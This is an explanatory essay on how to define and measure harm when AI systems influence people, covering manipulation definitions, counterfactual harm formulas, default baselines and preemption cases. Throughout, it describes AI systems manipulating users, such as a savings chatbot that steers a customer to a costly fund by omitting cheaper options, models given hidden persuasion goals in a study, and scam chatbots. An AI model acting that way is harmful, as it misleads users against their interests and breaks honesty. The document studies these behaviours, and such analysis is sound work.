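# Judging AI influence by whether it leaves people worse off: counterfactual harm and the choice of baseline

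## What does it mean to say that an AI harmed someone by influencing them?

Conversational AI systems change what people believe, want and do. On one view, this influence harms a person if it leaves her worse off than she would otherwise have been. Philosophers have argued over this comparative idea of harm since at least the 1980s, and computer scientists have more recently put versions of it into formal models of cause and effect. The main difficulty is deciding what "otherwise" refers to, because usually more than one thing could have happened instead.

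Suppose a bank offers its customers a chatbot as a savings assistant and has configured it to favour one fund. A customer with some money in an ordinary account asks the assistant what to do with it. Everything the assistant tells her is true. It says that the fund has grown over the past several years and that many customers her age hold it. It leaves out the fund's yearly charge, which is fairly high, and a cheaper fund on the same platform that owns much the same shares. She asks a few questions, gets an accurate answer to each, and moves her money into the favoured fund.

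*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind study with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. In one task, people divided a hypothetical sum between a stable fund and a risky one. Some then chatted with a model instructed to push one of the funds, while others turned over cards that made a one-sided case. One set of instructions told the model to use manipulative tactics. Another gave it a hidden goal but told it not to invent misinformation or deceive. More people switched sides under either set of instructions than with the cards, and the two sets did not differ significantly on that measure. So a model told not to deceive can still change people's investment choices. But the funds were fictitious, and we can't tell from the study whether anyone who switched was worse off for it.

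### Influence, persuasion, manipulation, deception, coercion

"Influence" covers any effect on a person's beliefs, preferences or behaviour, intended or not. Akbulut and colleagues use "persuasion" for influence that aims to change a belief or an action. It includes both rational persuasion, which is open about its goal and relies on facts and reasons the person can check, and manipulation, which bypasses her reasoning or exploits its weaknesses. They treat deception, which is deliberately creating a false belief, as a special case of manipulation. Coercion is different because it takes away a person's options but leaves her reasoning intact, as when someone hands over a wallet at knifepoint.

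Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, instead distinguish types of influence by awareness. Influence that a person knows about is persuasion if she agrees to it and coercion if she does not, while influence she does not know about is manipulation. One awkward result is that a person who recognizes a guilt trip and gives in anyway would count as coerced, whereas Akbulut and colleagues list appeals to guilt among their signs of manipulation.

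True statements can influence people in any of these ways. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a man who wants to keep a friend off a plane can tell the friend about recent crashes that really happened. The savings assistant's replies are also true. Whether they are deceptive depends on whether the assistant aims to create a false belief, such as that no cheaper fund exists, and that is hard to establish for software.

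### Four features of AI manipulation

Carroll and colleagues were interested in systems that manipulate people without any designer wanting them to. They found that existing definitions of manipulation differ over four features.

Training gives a system an incentive to change people if changing them would raise the reward it receives. A causal influence diagram can represent this incentive by graphing the system's decisions, the relevant facts about the world, and the quantity that training maximises. The incentive exists when a path runs from a decision to that quantity through the person's state of mind. For example, a recommender system whose training rewards clicks over many months may do better if its users become more predictable. But a system can have such an incentive and never learn to act on it, and an untrained, randomly initialised system could produce manipulative output by chance,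 without any incentive to do so.

A system has intent, in their sense, if we can understand it as planning how its behaviour will serve some objective. They say explicitly that this is not a claim about machine minds. One possible test is to change the circumstances and see whether the system adapts to keep influencing the person. There is no agreed way to measure intent, which is a reason to leave it out of a definition of manipulation. But without it, a system that stumbles on a harmful trick once, while trying actions at random, would count as a manipulator.

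Covertness is the degree to which the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it, but they cannot say exactly what she has to be unaware of. The bank's customer knows she is talking to a chatbot but not that it favours a fund, and she presumably doesn't know how its makers trained it.

Classifying influence as harmful, neutral or beneficial requires taking a position on what is good for people, whereas the difficulty with intent is largely one of measurement. For example, many more people register as organ donors when the form registers them by default, mostly out of inertia. This could be called beneficial manipulation, or it could be called harmful because it bypasses deliberation. Some researchers avoid the problem by treating all intentional influence as manipulation, harmful or not. That seems too strong,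 since a program that orders maths exercises so that pupils learn more from them would count as manipulation, simply because its purpose is to change what pupils believe.

The disagreement has not gone away since. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment that drew on more than 100 experts, define manipulation as influencing someone towards a goal without her full awareness or understanding. They then add that the line is contentious in practice, and that researchers disagree about how to identify harmful manipulation and separate it from legitimate influence. Recent papers bear them out:

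- *CogManip* (2026), a test of manipulative behaviour in chatbots, takes its definition from Carroll and colleagues and makes covertness part of it.
- *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) has manipulation operating covertly only "often".
- *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) gives special mention to hidden or unfair means, but it treats any significant shift of opinion as successful "persuasion and manipulation". By that measure GPT-5.2 succeeded 82.6% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 98.8%.

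Under the DeepMind definition, those last figures are not rates of manipulation, because good arguments shift opinions too. In one experiment, 2,190 people discussed a conspiracy theory with a model for three turns. Their belief in the theory fell by 16.5 percentage points, and the effect was still there two months later. Bengio and colleagues, who summarise the experiment, call this arguably beneficial persuasion. A test that measures only the size of the shift cannot distinguish it from a shift caused by deception.

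Akbulut and colleagues address this problem by distinguishing process harm from outcome harm. Process harm lies in how someone was influenced, and on their view manipulation always involves it. Outcome harm occurs only if the influence changes the person in a way that goes against her interests. (Whether manipulation requires a bad outcome is a separate dispute.) Outcomes are sometimes the main legal test. The European Union's AI Act, as they describe it, prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where these cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Applying such a rule requires knowing what it means for a person to end up worse off.

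### Worse off than what?

The standard answer, the counterfactual comparative account, says that an act harms a person if she would have been better off had it not happened. Hanna (2015), in *Harm: Omission, Preemption, Freedom*, states this in terms of possible worlds. An event harms her if she is better off in the most similar world where it does not occur. For the bank's customer, the event is the assistant's replies, so the account compares how she actually fares with how she fares in the most similar world without them.

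Small details can affect which world is nearest. Hanna discusses a man who buys a hat for a friend and then decides to keep it. If he was selfish all along, the nearest world in which he does not change his mind may still be one where the friend gets no hat. If he kept it only because a fashion critic mocked it, the nearest world may be one where he ignores the mockery and gives the friend the hat. On this account, the friend may be harmed only in the version with the critic, even though the friend misses out on the same hat in both.

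This is an account of overall harm. An event can also harm someone in one respect (philosophers call this pro tanto harm) while leaving them better off on balance. Unruh (2022), in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, gives the example of a footballer who twists her ankle while scoring an important goal. The fund's high charge could be a harm in this sense whether or not the purchase was harmful overall. The account also doesn't cover blame. A boulder harms a hiker as much when it rolls onto him by itself as when someone pushes it, so one can apply the account to an AI system without first deciding whether the system intends anything.

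Two rival accounts of harm drop the comparison with what would have happened otherwise. On the temporal account, a person suffers harm if she is worse off than she was before. This has the advantage of needing no speculation about what might have happened instead. But suppose a doctor gives a dying patient a drug that slows her decline. The patient is still worse off the next day, yet it would be odd to say that the doctor harmed her. (Unruh replies that the patient does suffer harm, but that the doctor doesn't cause it.) The temporal account also implies that almost no investment advice given in a rising market is harmful, however poor the advice.

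On the non-comparative account, harm is being in a bad state, whatever the alternative was. Rabenberg (2015), in *Harm*, objects that a billionaire who loses a thousand dollars suffers a mild harm, and that a genius who is left with average intelligence after a brain injury is also harmed, though neither is badly off. The same would be true of a wealthy customer who loses a lot of money because of bad advice.

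Unruh rejects the counterfactual account and combines the other two. She distinguishes being in a harmed state from being harmed by somebody else, and thinks the counterfactual account explains the first poorly and draws its appeal from the second. AI influence usually raises the second issue, because we want to know whether the assistant's replies made the difference as well as whether the customer is in a bad way. Her criticism is therefore less serious here than it would be for a general theory of harm. The account has other problems. Klocksiem (2012), in *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm*, lists five standing objections, including one based on cases where something else would have done the damage anyway.

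Carroll and colleagues faced the problem of what to compare a user with. One proposal in the AI literature is to compare her with her own initial state and treat any large change as harmful. This is the temporal account again, and it fails because people change anyway, often for the better, as when a news feed keeps someone informed. Another proposal is to estimate how a user would have changed with no recommender system at all. But "no recommender" could mean a random feed, a feed with the newest posts first, a competitor's system, or no platform.

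### A small causal model

Structural causal models make this kind of comparison precise. Each model has variables and equations that state how each variable depends on its causes. The model takes some variables, the background factors, as given. *Causality: A Brief Introduction*, by Hammond, Everitt, Richens and colleagues, explains the method with a lawn sprinkler. The version below uses an AI message and made-up numbers.

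An assistant either recommends a herbal sleep aid (M = 1) or stays silent (M = 0). The user either takes the sleep aid (C = 1) or does not (C = 0). The next morning she is either alert (W = 1) or groggy (W = 0), and W stands in for her well-being. Suppose everyone who takes the sleep aid wakes up groggy and everyone who doesn't wakes up alert, so W = 1 − C. Her choice depends on the message and on a background factor, her type. Out of every ten users, two take the sleep aid whatever the assistant does, five take it only if the assistant recommends it, and three never take it. The assistant sends its message without regard to type.

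Intervening on a variable means setting its value from outside and letting everything downstream follow. Making the assistant silent, for example, is usually written do(M = 0). Under do(M = 0), 20% of users take the sleep aid and 80% wake up alert. Under do(M = 1), 70% take it and 30% wake up alert. An intervention changes only what is downstream of it. If someone hides the bottle, which sets C to 0, the user's morning changes but the assistant's message does not.

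A counterfactual question is about a particular case that has already happened. A user got the recommendation, took the sleep aid and woke up groggy. Would she have been alert if the assistant had stayed silent? The answer takes three steps:

1. Update the background factors on what actually happened. She took the sleep aid, so she is not one of the three who never do. That leaves two chances in seven that she would take it regardless, and five in seven that she needed the recommendation.
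2. Intervene: set M to 0 and keep her type as it is.
3. Predict. If she needed the recommendation, she now skips the sleep aid and wakes up alert. The probability is 5/7, or about 71%.

The 80% from the intervention was about users in general, while the 71% is about her, given what she did. Judging harm to a particular person requires the second kind of number, which is harder to get because it requires knowing how each type of person would respond. Hammond and colleagues concede that such relationships are often hard to determine in practice.

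The model replaces Hanna's "nearest world" with something one can calculate: the same background factors, with one variable reset. *Counterfactual harm* (2022), by Richens and colleagues, builds a formal measure of harm on this idea. But somebody still has to decide what to reset the variable to. In the sleep example the only alternative to the message was silence. The savings assistant could have kept quiet, or it could have given different advice. There are three main candidates for the baseline, the alternative with which one compares the person's actual situation:

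- The no-action baseline is what would have happened without the AI's influence.
- The default-policy baseline is what would have happened had the system followed a stated standard or its ordinary way of acting, such as listing every fund with its charges.
- The ideal-adviser baseline is what would have happened had the person received advice from someone fully informed, rational and concerned only for her good.

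There may be no single right choice among these baselines. The philosopher Alastair Norcross holds that an act is only better or worse for a person than particular alternatives, and that context determines which alternative people have in mind when they speak of harm. Eggleston, in *Some Acts Really Harm*, argues against him that an act can harm someone without any such qualification. If Norcross is right, "the assistant harmed her" is incomplete until the speaker names the alternative.

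## How do causal models define being made worse off?

Two 2022 papers define harm using structural causal models, and each adds an input that the phrase "worse off than otherwise" leaves unspecified. *Counterfactual harm*, by Richens and colleagues, adds a default action, which replaces the actual one in the calculation. *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, by Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, adds a default utility, a level of well-being below which an outcome can count as harm. The two approaches usually agree. When they disagree, it is often because someone failed to help, as the savings assistant did when it left out the cheaper fund.

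### Shortfall from a default action

Richens and colleagues consider an agent that takes one action affecting one person, the user. Her utility measures how well things go for her by her own preferences. The agent may have quite different aims and may know nothing about hers. The harm to her is

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

where the sum runs over every possible value of y*. (For continuous outcomes it becomes an integral.) The symbols are as follows:

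- a is the action that the agent took, and y is the outcome that followed.
- x is the context, meaning the relevant facts that the action cannot affect, such as the user's age.
- ā is the default action, and y* is an outcome that might have followed from it.
- P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) is the probability that the default action would have led to y*, given what actually happened. It comes from the three steps of updating, intervening and predicting.
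- U(a, x, y) is the user's actual utility, and U(ā, x, y*) is the utility she would have had under the default action.
- max{0, …} keeps the difference if she would have been better off under the default action and otherwise replaces it with zero.

Harm is therefore how far we should expect her actual utility to fall short of her utility under the default action, given what happened. Swapping the two utilities inside the brackets gives the formula for benefit.

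In the sleep-aid example, let utility be 1 for an alert morning and 0 for a groggy one, and let the default action be silence. A user who took the sleep aid after getting the recommendation and woke up groggy would have had a 5/7 chance of waking up alert under silence, so the harm to her is 5/7. A user who got the recommendation and ignored it suffered no harm, because she would have been alert either way. To judge the recommendation before sending it, one averages the harm over its possible outcomes. Half of all users take the sleep aid only because of the recommendation, so the recommendation's expected harm is 0.5.

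The formula replaces negative differences with zero before averaging, so gains and losses do not cancel. Suppose a message is equally likely to leave the user ten points better off or ten points worse off than silence would have. The average change is zero, but the expected harm and expected benefit are each five points.

### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

Richens and colleagues motivate the definition with a medical example. Without treatment, half of the patients with a certain disease recover and the rest die. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20% through an allergic reaction. Both treatments therefore have a recovery rate of 80%. An agent that looks only at recovery rates has no reason to prefer either one, but according to the paper, doctors systematically favour treatment 1.

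To calculate the harm we need to know how each kind of patient would respond to each option. The paper's causal model has three background factors: half of the patients are robust enough to recover untreated, 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to treatment 2. The model treats these factors as independent of each other. With recovery worth 1, death worth 0 and no treatment as the default action, the results for every 100 patients are:

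| | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recover | 50 | 80 | 80 |
| Die, but would have recovered untreated | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Recover, but would have died untreated | 0 | 30 | 40 |

The expected harm of treatment 1 is zero, because anyone who dies after taking it would have died without it. Treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.1, which is the probability that a patient is both robust (0.5) and allergic (0.2).

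The figure of 0.1 depends on the assumption of independence. If the allergy occurred only in patients whom the disease would have killed, treatment 2 would harm nobody on this definition. If it occurred only in robust patients, the harm would be 0.2. The recovery rates would be the same in all these cases, so researchers could not tell them apart using a trial that recorded only who recovered.

### Giving harm extra weight

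In the table, the second treatment's extra benefit exactly offsets its harm: 40 − 10 is 30, the same as 30 − 0. This holds in general. Richens and colleagues prove that an action's expected benefit minus its expected harm equals the difference between its expected utility and that of the default action:

E[b | a, x] − E[h | a, x] = E[U | a, x] − E[U | ā, x]

For any actual outcome paired with any outcome under the default, either the gain or the loss is zero, so the gain minus the loss equals the difference between the two utilities. Averaging over all the pairs proves the theorem. The sleep-aid recommendation has an expected harm of 0.5 and no benefit, and it lowers the share of alert users by the same amount, from 80% to 30%.

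One consequence is that a system that maximises expected utility is indifferent to harm as such. It will accept any amount of extra harm in return for an equal amount of extra benefit. Many people would want a doctor to be more cautious than that, and perhaps an AI adviser too. So the paper proposes a harm-penalised utility:

V = U − λh

Here λ is the system's harm aversion. If λ is zero, the system maximises expected utility as before. If λ is positive, it accepts one more unit of harm only for at least 1 + λ more units of benefit. If λ is negative, it gives up utility to do harm. In the medical example, treatment 1 scores 0.8 whatever λ is, while treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so a system with any positive λ chooses treatment 1.

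Harm aversion is different from ordinary caution about risk. In another of the paper's examples, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by any factor up to 20, make a trade that adds $10 to her return for certain, or cancel the investment and give back the $80. The default action is to leave the investment alone.

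An assistant that maximises the expected return multiplies the investment by 20, which turns a loss of $100 into a loss of $2,000. A risk-averse assistant subtracts a penalty for variance. However large the penalty, it never makes the clever trade, even though the trade could only have made Alice better off, and once the penalty is large enough it cancels the investment. This is because the penalty also covers the market's swings, which would have happened whatever the assistant did. A harm-averse assistant never cancels the investment, but it makes the clever trade only if its harm penalty, λ, is above about 12. Below that, it multiplies the investment by 20, just like the assistant that ignores harm.

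Richens and colleagues argue that methods without counterfactuals, such as training a system on people's ratings of what it did, don't give the same protection in general. They call an objective factual if one can calculate it from the context, the action and the outcome alone, as is true of most training objectives. They call an action strictly harmful if some other action offers at least as much expected utility with less expected harm. Raters could mark deaths after treatment 2 more severely than deaths after treatment 1, and in the original setting that would be enough. But they prove that for any factual objective, there is some change in how actions lead to outcomes that makes the objective favour a strictly harmful action, even if the system retrains in the new conditions. The proof assumes that the user's utility depends at least partly on outcomes, not only on the agent's action.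 It is an existence proof, so it doesn't show how often such changes occur in practice.

The paper also applies the penalty to a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, fitted to data from randomised trials. The dose that improves symptoms most on average is 19.3 mg a day, and with λ at 100 the best dose falls to 17.3 mg. Some lower doses cut the expected harm by 90% and reduce the average improvement by only 2%. However, "harm" here means only that a patient's symptoms are worse than they would have been without the drug, so it excludes side effects. The result also depends on the model's assumptions about how the same patient would have responded to other doses, which no trial measures directly.

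### Causing an outcome below a default utility

On the definition from Richens and colleagues, an action harms the user only if she would have been better off under the default action. Beckers and colleagues regard this but-for dependence as too narrow an idea of cause. A robbery seems to harm the victim even if a second thief was about to rob him anyway. (Richens and colleagues deal with such cases by counting harm only along chosen causal paths.) They start instead from actual causation, in a version due to Halpern, and make it contrastive. The question becomes whether an event X = x, rather than some alternative X = x′, caused an outcome O = o rather than O = o′. In the definition of Beckers and colleagues, it did so if three conditions hold:

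- AC1: X = x and O = o both actually happened.
- AC2: There are some other variables, possibly none, such that changing X to x′ while holding these variables at their actual values gives the outcome o′.
- AC3: The cause has no superfluous parts, so that no smaller part of X = x would satisfy the first two conditions.

If AC2 holds with no variables held fixed, the outcome depends on the event in the ordinary but-for sense. Actual causation is the wider notion because it also allows some facts to be held fixed.

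The definition of harm then adds a utility for each outcome and a default utility d. An event X = x with outcome o harms a person if H1 and H2 hold, and it strictly harms her if H3 holds as well:

- H1: The utility of o is lower than d.
- H2: For some alternative x′ and some outcome o′ that is better for her than o, X = x rather than x′ caused o rather than o′.
- H3: The outcome that x′ would really have led to, with nothing held fixed, is no worse for her than o.

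H1 is not enough to define harm, even when the event caused the outcome. Suppose a patient has a disease that surgery can relieve only for a time. The obvious default for any patient is to be alive and healthy, and she is still below that level after a successful operation. It would be strange to say that the surgeon harmed her, since nothing he could have done would have left her better off. H2 excludes this case by requiring a better outcome to compare with the actual one.

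An example with a self-driving car shows the difference between harm and strict harm. The car detects a stationary vehicle ahead. By design it gives its driver, Bob, ten seconds to take over, but it will hit the vehicle in eight. It steers into the safety fence, and Bob is injured. Had it done nothing, his injuries would have been much worse. The utilities are 1 for no injury, 0.5 for hitting the fence and 0 for hitting the stationary vehicle, and the default utility is 1.

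H1 holds because 0.5 is less than 1. For H2, we hold fixed that the car did not hit the stationary vehicle. If it had also not steered into the fence, Bob would have been unhurt, so steering rather than not steering caused a mild injury rather than none. On this definition the car harmed Bob. But not steering would actually have caused a severe injury, so H3 fails and the harm is not strict.

Bob might say that the car could have alerted him, and that he would have swerved around the vehicle and back into his lane. If the model includes alerting him as a third option, and if he is right about his driving, then the car strictly harmed him. The manufacturer and Bob disagree about which options belong in the model. Beckers and colleagues aim only to state this disagreement precisely, not to settle it. They also think that harm and strict harm rarely differ.

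Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, turn the definition into an amount. Where X = x rather than x′ caused o rather than o′, the harm relative to that alternative is

max{0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o)}

and the harm overall is the largest such value among all the alternatives. The default utility therefore works as a ceiling, and missing out on anything above it does not count. An amount of this kind depends heavily on where the ceiling is. Suppose a patient can take a medicine that keeps her stable, with utility 0.5, or have an operation that will almost certainly cure her but might kill her. With full health as the default, the operation has the lower expected harm. If she has taken the medicine for years and 0.5 is now the default, the medicine causes no harm and the operation causes some.

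### Harming and failing to benefit

Alice thinks about giving Bob a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Bob would have been better off with the clubs, so on the plain counterfactual account, her decision harmed him. Most people would say she merely failed to benefit him, and philosophers regard the case as one of the more serious problems for the account.

For Richens and colleagues, whether Alice harms Bob by keeping the golf clubs depends on the default action. Alice has no obligation to give Bob anything, so the natural default is that she keeps the clubs. Her actual action is the same as the default, so the harm is zero. But if Alice is a clerk in a golf shop and Bob has already paid, the natural default is that she hands over the clubs. If having the clubs is worth 1 to Bob and not having them is worth 0, keeping them then causes a harm of 1.

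Beckers and colleagues reach the same two verdicts using the default utility. If Bob has no reason to expect the clubs, the default is his utility without them. He is not below it, so H1 fails. They then suppose that the giver is a professional golfer who has bought Bob, his caddy of many years, clubs at the start of every season. The default is now plausibly Bob's utility with clubs, so keeping them from him is harmful.

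Their other example is a customer who decides not to tip a waiter. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips and nearly always receive them, the default is plausibly the waiter's utility with a tip, so the customer has harmed the waiter. In European countries where nobody expects a tip, the default is the waiter's utility without one, so there is no harm. A definition based on default actions instead of default utilities would treat tipping as the default in the United States and not tipping as the default in those European countries.

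A variant in *Quantifying Harm* shows the effect of requiring a better alternative. The bill is $100, the usual tip is $20, and the waiter's utility is the tip divided by 100, so the default utility is 0.2. Alice has only $5 and no other way to tip. If she leaves all of it, she has not harmed the waiter, even though he is below the default, because she could not have done better. If she leaves $1, the harm is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. If she has $30, leaving all of it would maximise the waiter's utility, but any tip of $20 or more causes no harm.

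The golf clubs and the tip have the same causal structure. They differ in what people may reasonably expect of each other, which enters the calculation only through the default. The savings assistant's silence about the cheaper fund is similar. If the assistant is a salesperson, the bank can say that it only failed to benefit the customer. But if it is an adviser with a duty to compare products, leaving out the cheaper fund looks much more like the clerk keeping clubs that Bob had paid for. We can't use either definition to determine whether the assistant is a salesperson or an adviser.

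### Default actions or default utilities?

Each group has criticised the other's choice. Beckers and colleagues object that if the baseline is a default action, an agent that performs it never counts as harming anyone, because the formula compares the action with itself. Suppose a doctor follows the clinical guidelines and prescribes a drug, and the patient has a very rare allergic reaction far worse than her original illness. The doctor clearly harmed her, if only by accident. But following the guidelines is an obvious choice of default action, and under that default the formula gives zero harm.

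Richens and colleagues reply that the default depends on the question being asked and doesn't imply moral approval. No action is harmful compared with itself, just as no drug has any effect compared with itself. To ask whether the drug harmed the patient, we compare it with no drug, and the harm is positive. If the concern is negligence, we compare it with standard practice. This is close to Norcross's view of harm, and Richens and colleagues add that "Was the treatment effective?" also needs a comparison.

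This reply seems correct, but it implies that a harm score of zero means little unless we know which default was used. A company that picks its own product's usual behaviour as the default will always score zero when the product behaves as usual.

Richens and colleagues also argue that default utilities lead to blaming people who only failed to help. They change the golf-club case by adding a thief, Eve, who plans to rob Bob but would not dare to if he were holding a club. Alice knows nothing of this and keeps her clubs, and Eve robs him. We surely want to say that Eve harmed Bob, so the default utility has to be higher than his utility after the robbery. But then H1 holds for Alice's decision as well. H2 also holds, because if she had given him the clubs he would have had them and kept his money. So Alice harmed Bob too. With default actions, one can ask about Eve against a default of not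 robbing and about Alice against a default of not giving, and only Eve comes out as harmful. (The paper's case of a drowning soldier makes a similar complaint about actual causation.)

One could defend default utilities by using a higher default when asking about Eve than when asking about Alice. The definition allows the default to depend on the context, so this may be legitimate. But the default utility would then vary with the act in question, much as a default action does, and the two proposals would no longer differ much.

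Another objection concerns harms that someone else repairs. Suppose Bob has one dollar. Alice steals some amount from him through his credit card, and Eve takes pity on him and gives him the same amount. If the default utility is that of having one dollar, H1 fails and the theft counts as harmless. To count the full theft as harm, we would have to raise the default by the amount stolen, but the default should not depend on how much Alice takes. Although this is a real problem, it also affects the basic definition of Richens and colleagues. Without the theft there would have been no gift, so their definition also gives a harm of zero, and they need the version that follows chosen causal paths to get the answer they want.

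The two groups also score the two treatments differently. In *Quantifying Harm*, treatment 1 harms 16% of patients and treatment 2 harms 20%, compared with 0% and 10% for Richens and colleagues. The scores differ partly because Beckers and colleagues compare all three options with each other and take being cured as the default utility. Of the 20% of patients who die after treatment 1, four in five would have survived on treatment 2, which gives 16%. Richens and colleagues would get the same 16% for treatment 1 if they made treatment 2 the default action. The scores also differ because the two groups use different ideas of causation. For treatment 2, comparison with treatment 1 again gives 16%, and the other 4% are patients who would have died under every option. Beckers and colleagues count them as harmed because the treatment killed them, not the disease.

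Richens and colleagues find it odd to attribute any harm to treatment 1, since it never leaves a patient worse off than no treatment would. People normally judge a medicine's harms against a placebo, and a drug that works less well than its rival is less beneficial rather than harmful. Beckers and colleagues reply that if no treatment is the default, a hospital that treats nobody harms nobody. They conclude that this default would make treating nobody preferable to treatment 2, even though treatment 2 raises the recovery rate from 50% to 80%.

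That would be true for someone who wanted only to minimise harm, but the harm-penalised objective also counts utility. Doing nothing scores 0.5 and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so doing nothing scores higher only if λ is above 3. Someone that averse to harm would want more than four units of benefit for each unit of harm, and treatment 2 provides exactly four. The objection is a good reason not to use harm as the only criterion, but it doesn't refute the definition.

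The definitions also differ in how practical they are to apply. The one used by Beckers and colleagues requires a search through alternative actions and sets of facts to hold fixed, and in the worst case the search time probably grows exponentially with the number of variables. Beckers and colleagues expect real models to have few variables with few possible values. Richens and colleagues point out that even their own dose model does not fit that description, because the dose can be any number. A chatbot also has far too many possible replies to list, so anyone applying the definition to conversation would first have to group them into a few types, such as "recommends the fund" and "lists every fund with its charges".

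Richens and colleagues show that in simple cases, with one action, one outcome and no uncertainty, strict harm occurs exactly when their measure is positive for at least one possible default action and the outcome is also below the default utility. Both groups leave the default to whoever builds the model. Beckers and colleagues say that they have no general recipe for choosing it, and that reasonable people can disagree. In one of their examples, a woman saves another from drowning but breaks the other woman's arm while pulling her out. Whether the rescuer harmed her depends partly on whether the model includes a rescue without a broken arm. If it does, the answer then depends on whether the default is a safe and painless rescue or what would have happened to her in the river.

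### Formal work since 2025

More recent papers mostly discuss whether such definitions should guide decisions, which statisticians were already debating in medicine. Dawid and Senn defend the usual rule of treating a patient if treatment raises the average chance of recovery. Mueller and Pearl want to give extra weight to the chance that treatment kills a patient who would have survived without it. In a 2026 expanded version of *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers and colleagues point out that the two sides differ only over λ, the extra weight on harm. Setting λ to zero gives the usual rule, by the benefit-minus-harm theorem.

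Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, show that a rule based on harm can rank three treatments in a circle. They invent an example about latent tuberculosis with six outcomes, from death (1) to a full cure without side effects (6). The intermediate outcomes are infection resistant to strong antibiotics (2), infection resistant to weak ones (3), unchanged latent infection (4), and a cure with side effects (5). The options have these results:

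| | Worse result | Better result |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die (1) | 5/6 stay latent (4) |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 get infection resistant to strong drugs (2) | 1/2 cured with side effects (5) |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 get infection resistant to weak drugs (3) | 1/6 cured without side effects (6) |

No matter how patients' outcomes under different options are matched up, at least half do better on strong antibiotics than on no treatment, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. So a doctor who switches whenever at least as many patients gain as lose will move from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones. But at least two-thirds of patients do better on no treatment than on weak antibiotics, so the doctor ends up with a more harmful option than the one she started with, even though each switch reduced harm.

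Sawant and Stensrud prefer "interventionist harm", which counts a treatment as harmful if its expected utility is lower than that of standard care. This definition always ranks treatments consistently once utilities are assigned to the outcomes, but the ranking depends on those utilities. In their example, one plausible set of utilities ranks strong antibiotics first and no treatment last, and another reverses the order.

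Their criticism applies to rules that count how many people are worse off. Richens and colleagues avoid the circle by measuring how much worse off people are. Suppose a doctor switches options only when the expected gain is at least 1 + λ times the expected loss, where λ ≥ 0. If switching from A to B and from B to C both pass this test, so does switching directly from A to C. The change in expected utility from A to C is the sum of the changes from the two switches, while the expected loss is at most the sum of their losses. So the tuberculosis case is a good argument against reporting only the share of users whom an AI system leaves worse off, which is probably the easiest number to report.

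*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures both the rate and the size of harm for systems that make a series of decisions. At each step it compares two actions, neither of which is a fixed default, and considers the people who would do worse under the action that is better on average. The harm rate is the proportion of such people, and the harm value is the expected loss. An action can be much better on average and still have a high harm rate if its effect varies a lot from person to person. For an assistant that talks to a user over many weeks, measuring harm at each step would be more useful than a single judgment of the whole relationship, though someone must still choose which action to compare against.

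All of these definitions assume that the causal model describes the world correctly. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) instead defines harm relative to an AI system's own model of the world. Given a situation in which a baseline decision turned out harmless, the definition uses the system's model to predict the outcome of a different decision. This comes closer to measuring what the system could have foreseen. A system with a mistaken model of its users might predict no harm from a message that does them considerable harm.

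## What if the person would have been misled anyway?

Suppose the bank's customer has a brother who owns the expensive fund and was going to recommend it to her that evening. If the savings assistant had said nothing, she would have bought the fund a few hours later. Compared with silence, the assistant's replies did her no harm. That would be true even if the fund had been a fraud and she had lost everything.

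Many philosophers regard cases like this as one of the most serious problems for the counterfactual comparative account. Ben Bradley, whom Beckers and colleagues quote, thought the counterexamples seemed fatal and wanted to replace the notion of harm with better-behaved ones. The problem matters in practice for AI influence because people rarely hear from only one persuader. Someone considering an investment may ask two chatbots about it and also see adverts, any one of which might have been enough to mislead them.

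### Two chatbots and one user

Dana has $10,000 in savings. Two unrelated scammers run chatbots called Acorn and Birch, and either bot can talk her into spending all $10,000 on the same worthless cryptocurrency.

In the preemption case, Acorn messages Dana and she spends the money. Birch messages only people who still have savings, so it doesn't message her. If Acorn hadn't messaged her, Birch would have persuaded her a minute later. In the overdetermination case, both bots message her at the same moment, and either message alone would have persuaded her.

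Let A be 1 if Acorn makes its pitch and 0 if it stays silent, and let B be the same for Birch. S is 1 if Dana keeps her savings and 0 if she loses them, and her utility is equal to S. In both cases she keeps her savings only if neither bot makes its pitch. The only difference between the models is in the equation for Birch:

| | Preemption | Overdetermination |
|---|---|---|
| Birch's pitch | B = 1 − A | B = 1 |
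| Dana's savings | S = (1 − A)(1 − B) | S = (1 − A)(1 − B) |
| What happened | A = 1, B = 0, S = 0 | A = 1, B = 1, S = 0 |
| If Acorn had been silent | A = 0, B = 1, S = 0 | A = 0, B = 1, S = 0 |

If Acorn's default action is silence, Dana's utility is 0 both in the actual world and under the default, so Acorn's harm is max{0, 0 − 0} = 0 in both the preemption and overdetermination cases. Birch's harm is also zero, because in the preemption case it did nothing, which is its default, and in the overdetermination case the calculation is the same as Acorn's. On this comparison, neither bot harmed Dana, even though she lost all her savings.

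The result is even stranger with more bots. Suppose ten bots message Dana, and each pitch has an independent one-in-two chance of being good enough to persuade her. She keeps her savings only if all ten pitches fail, which has a probability of about 0.001. Silencing one particular bot would save her only if its pitch is good enough and the other nine are not, which also has a probability of about 0.001. The expected harms of the ten bots therefore add up to only about 1% of her savings, although she is almost certain to lose all of them. Anyone who evaluated the bots one at a time, with the others still running, would conclude that each was nearly harmless.

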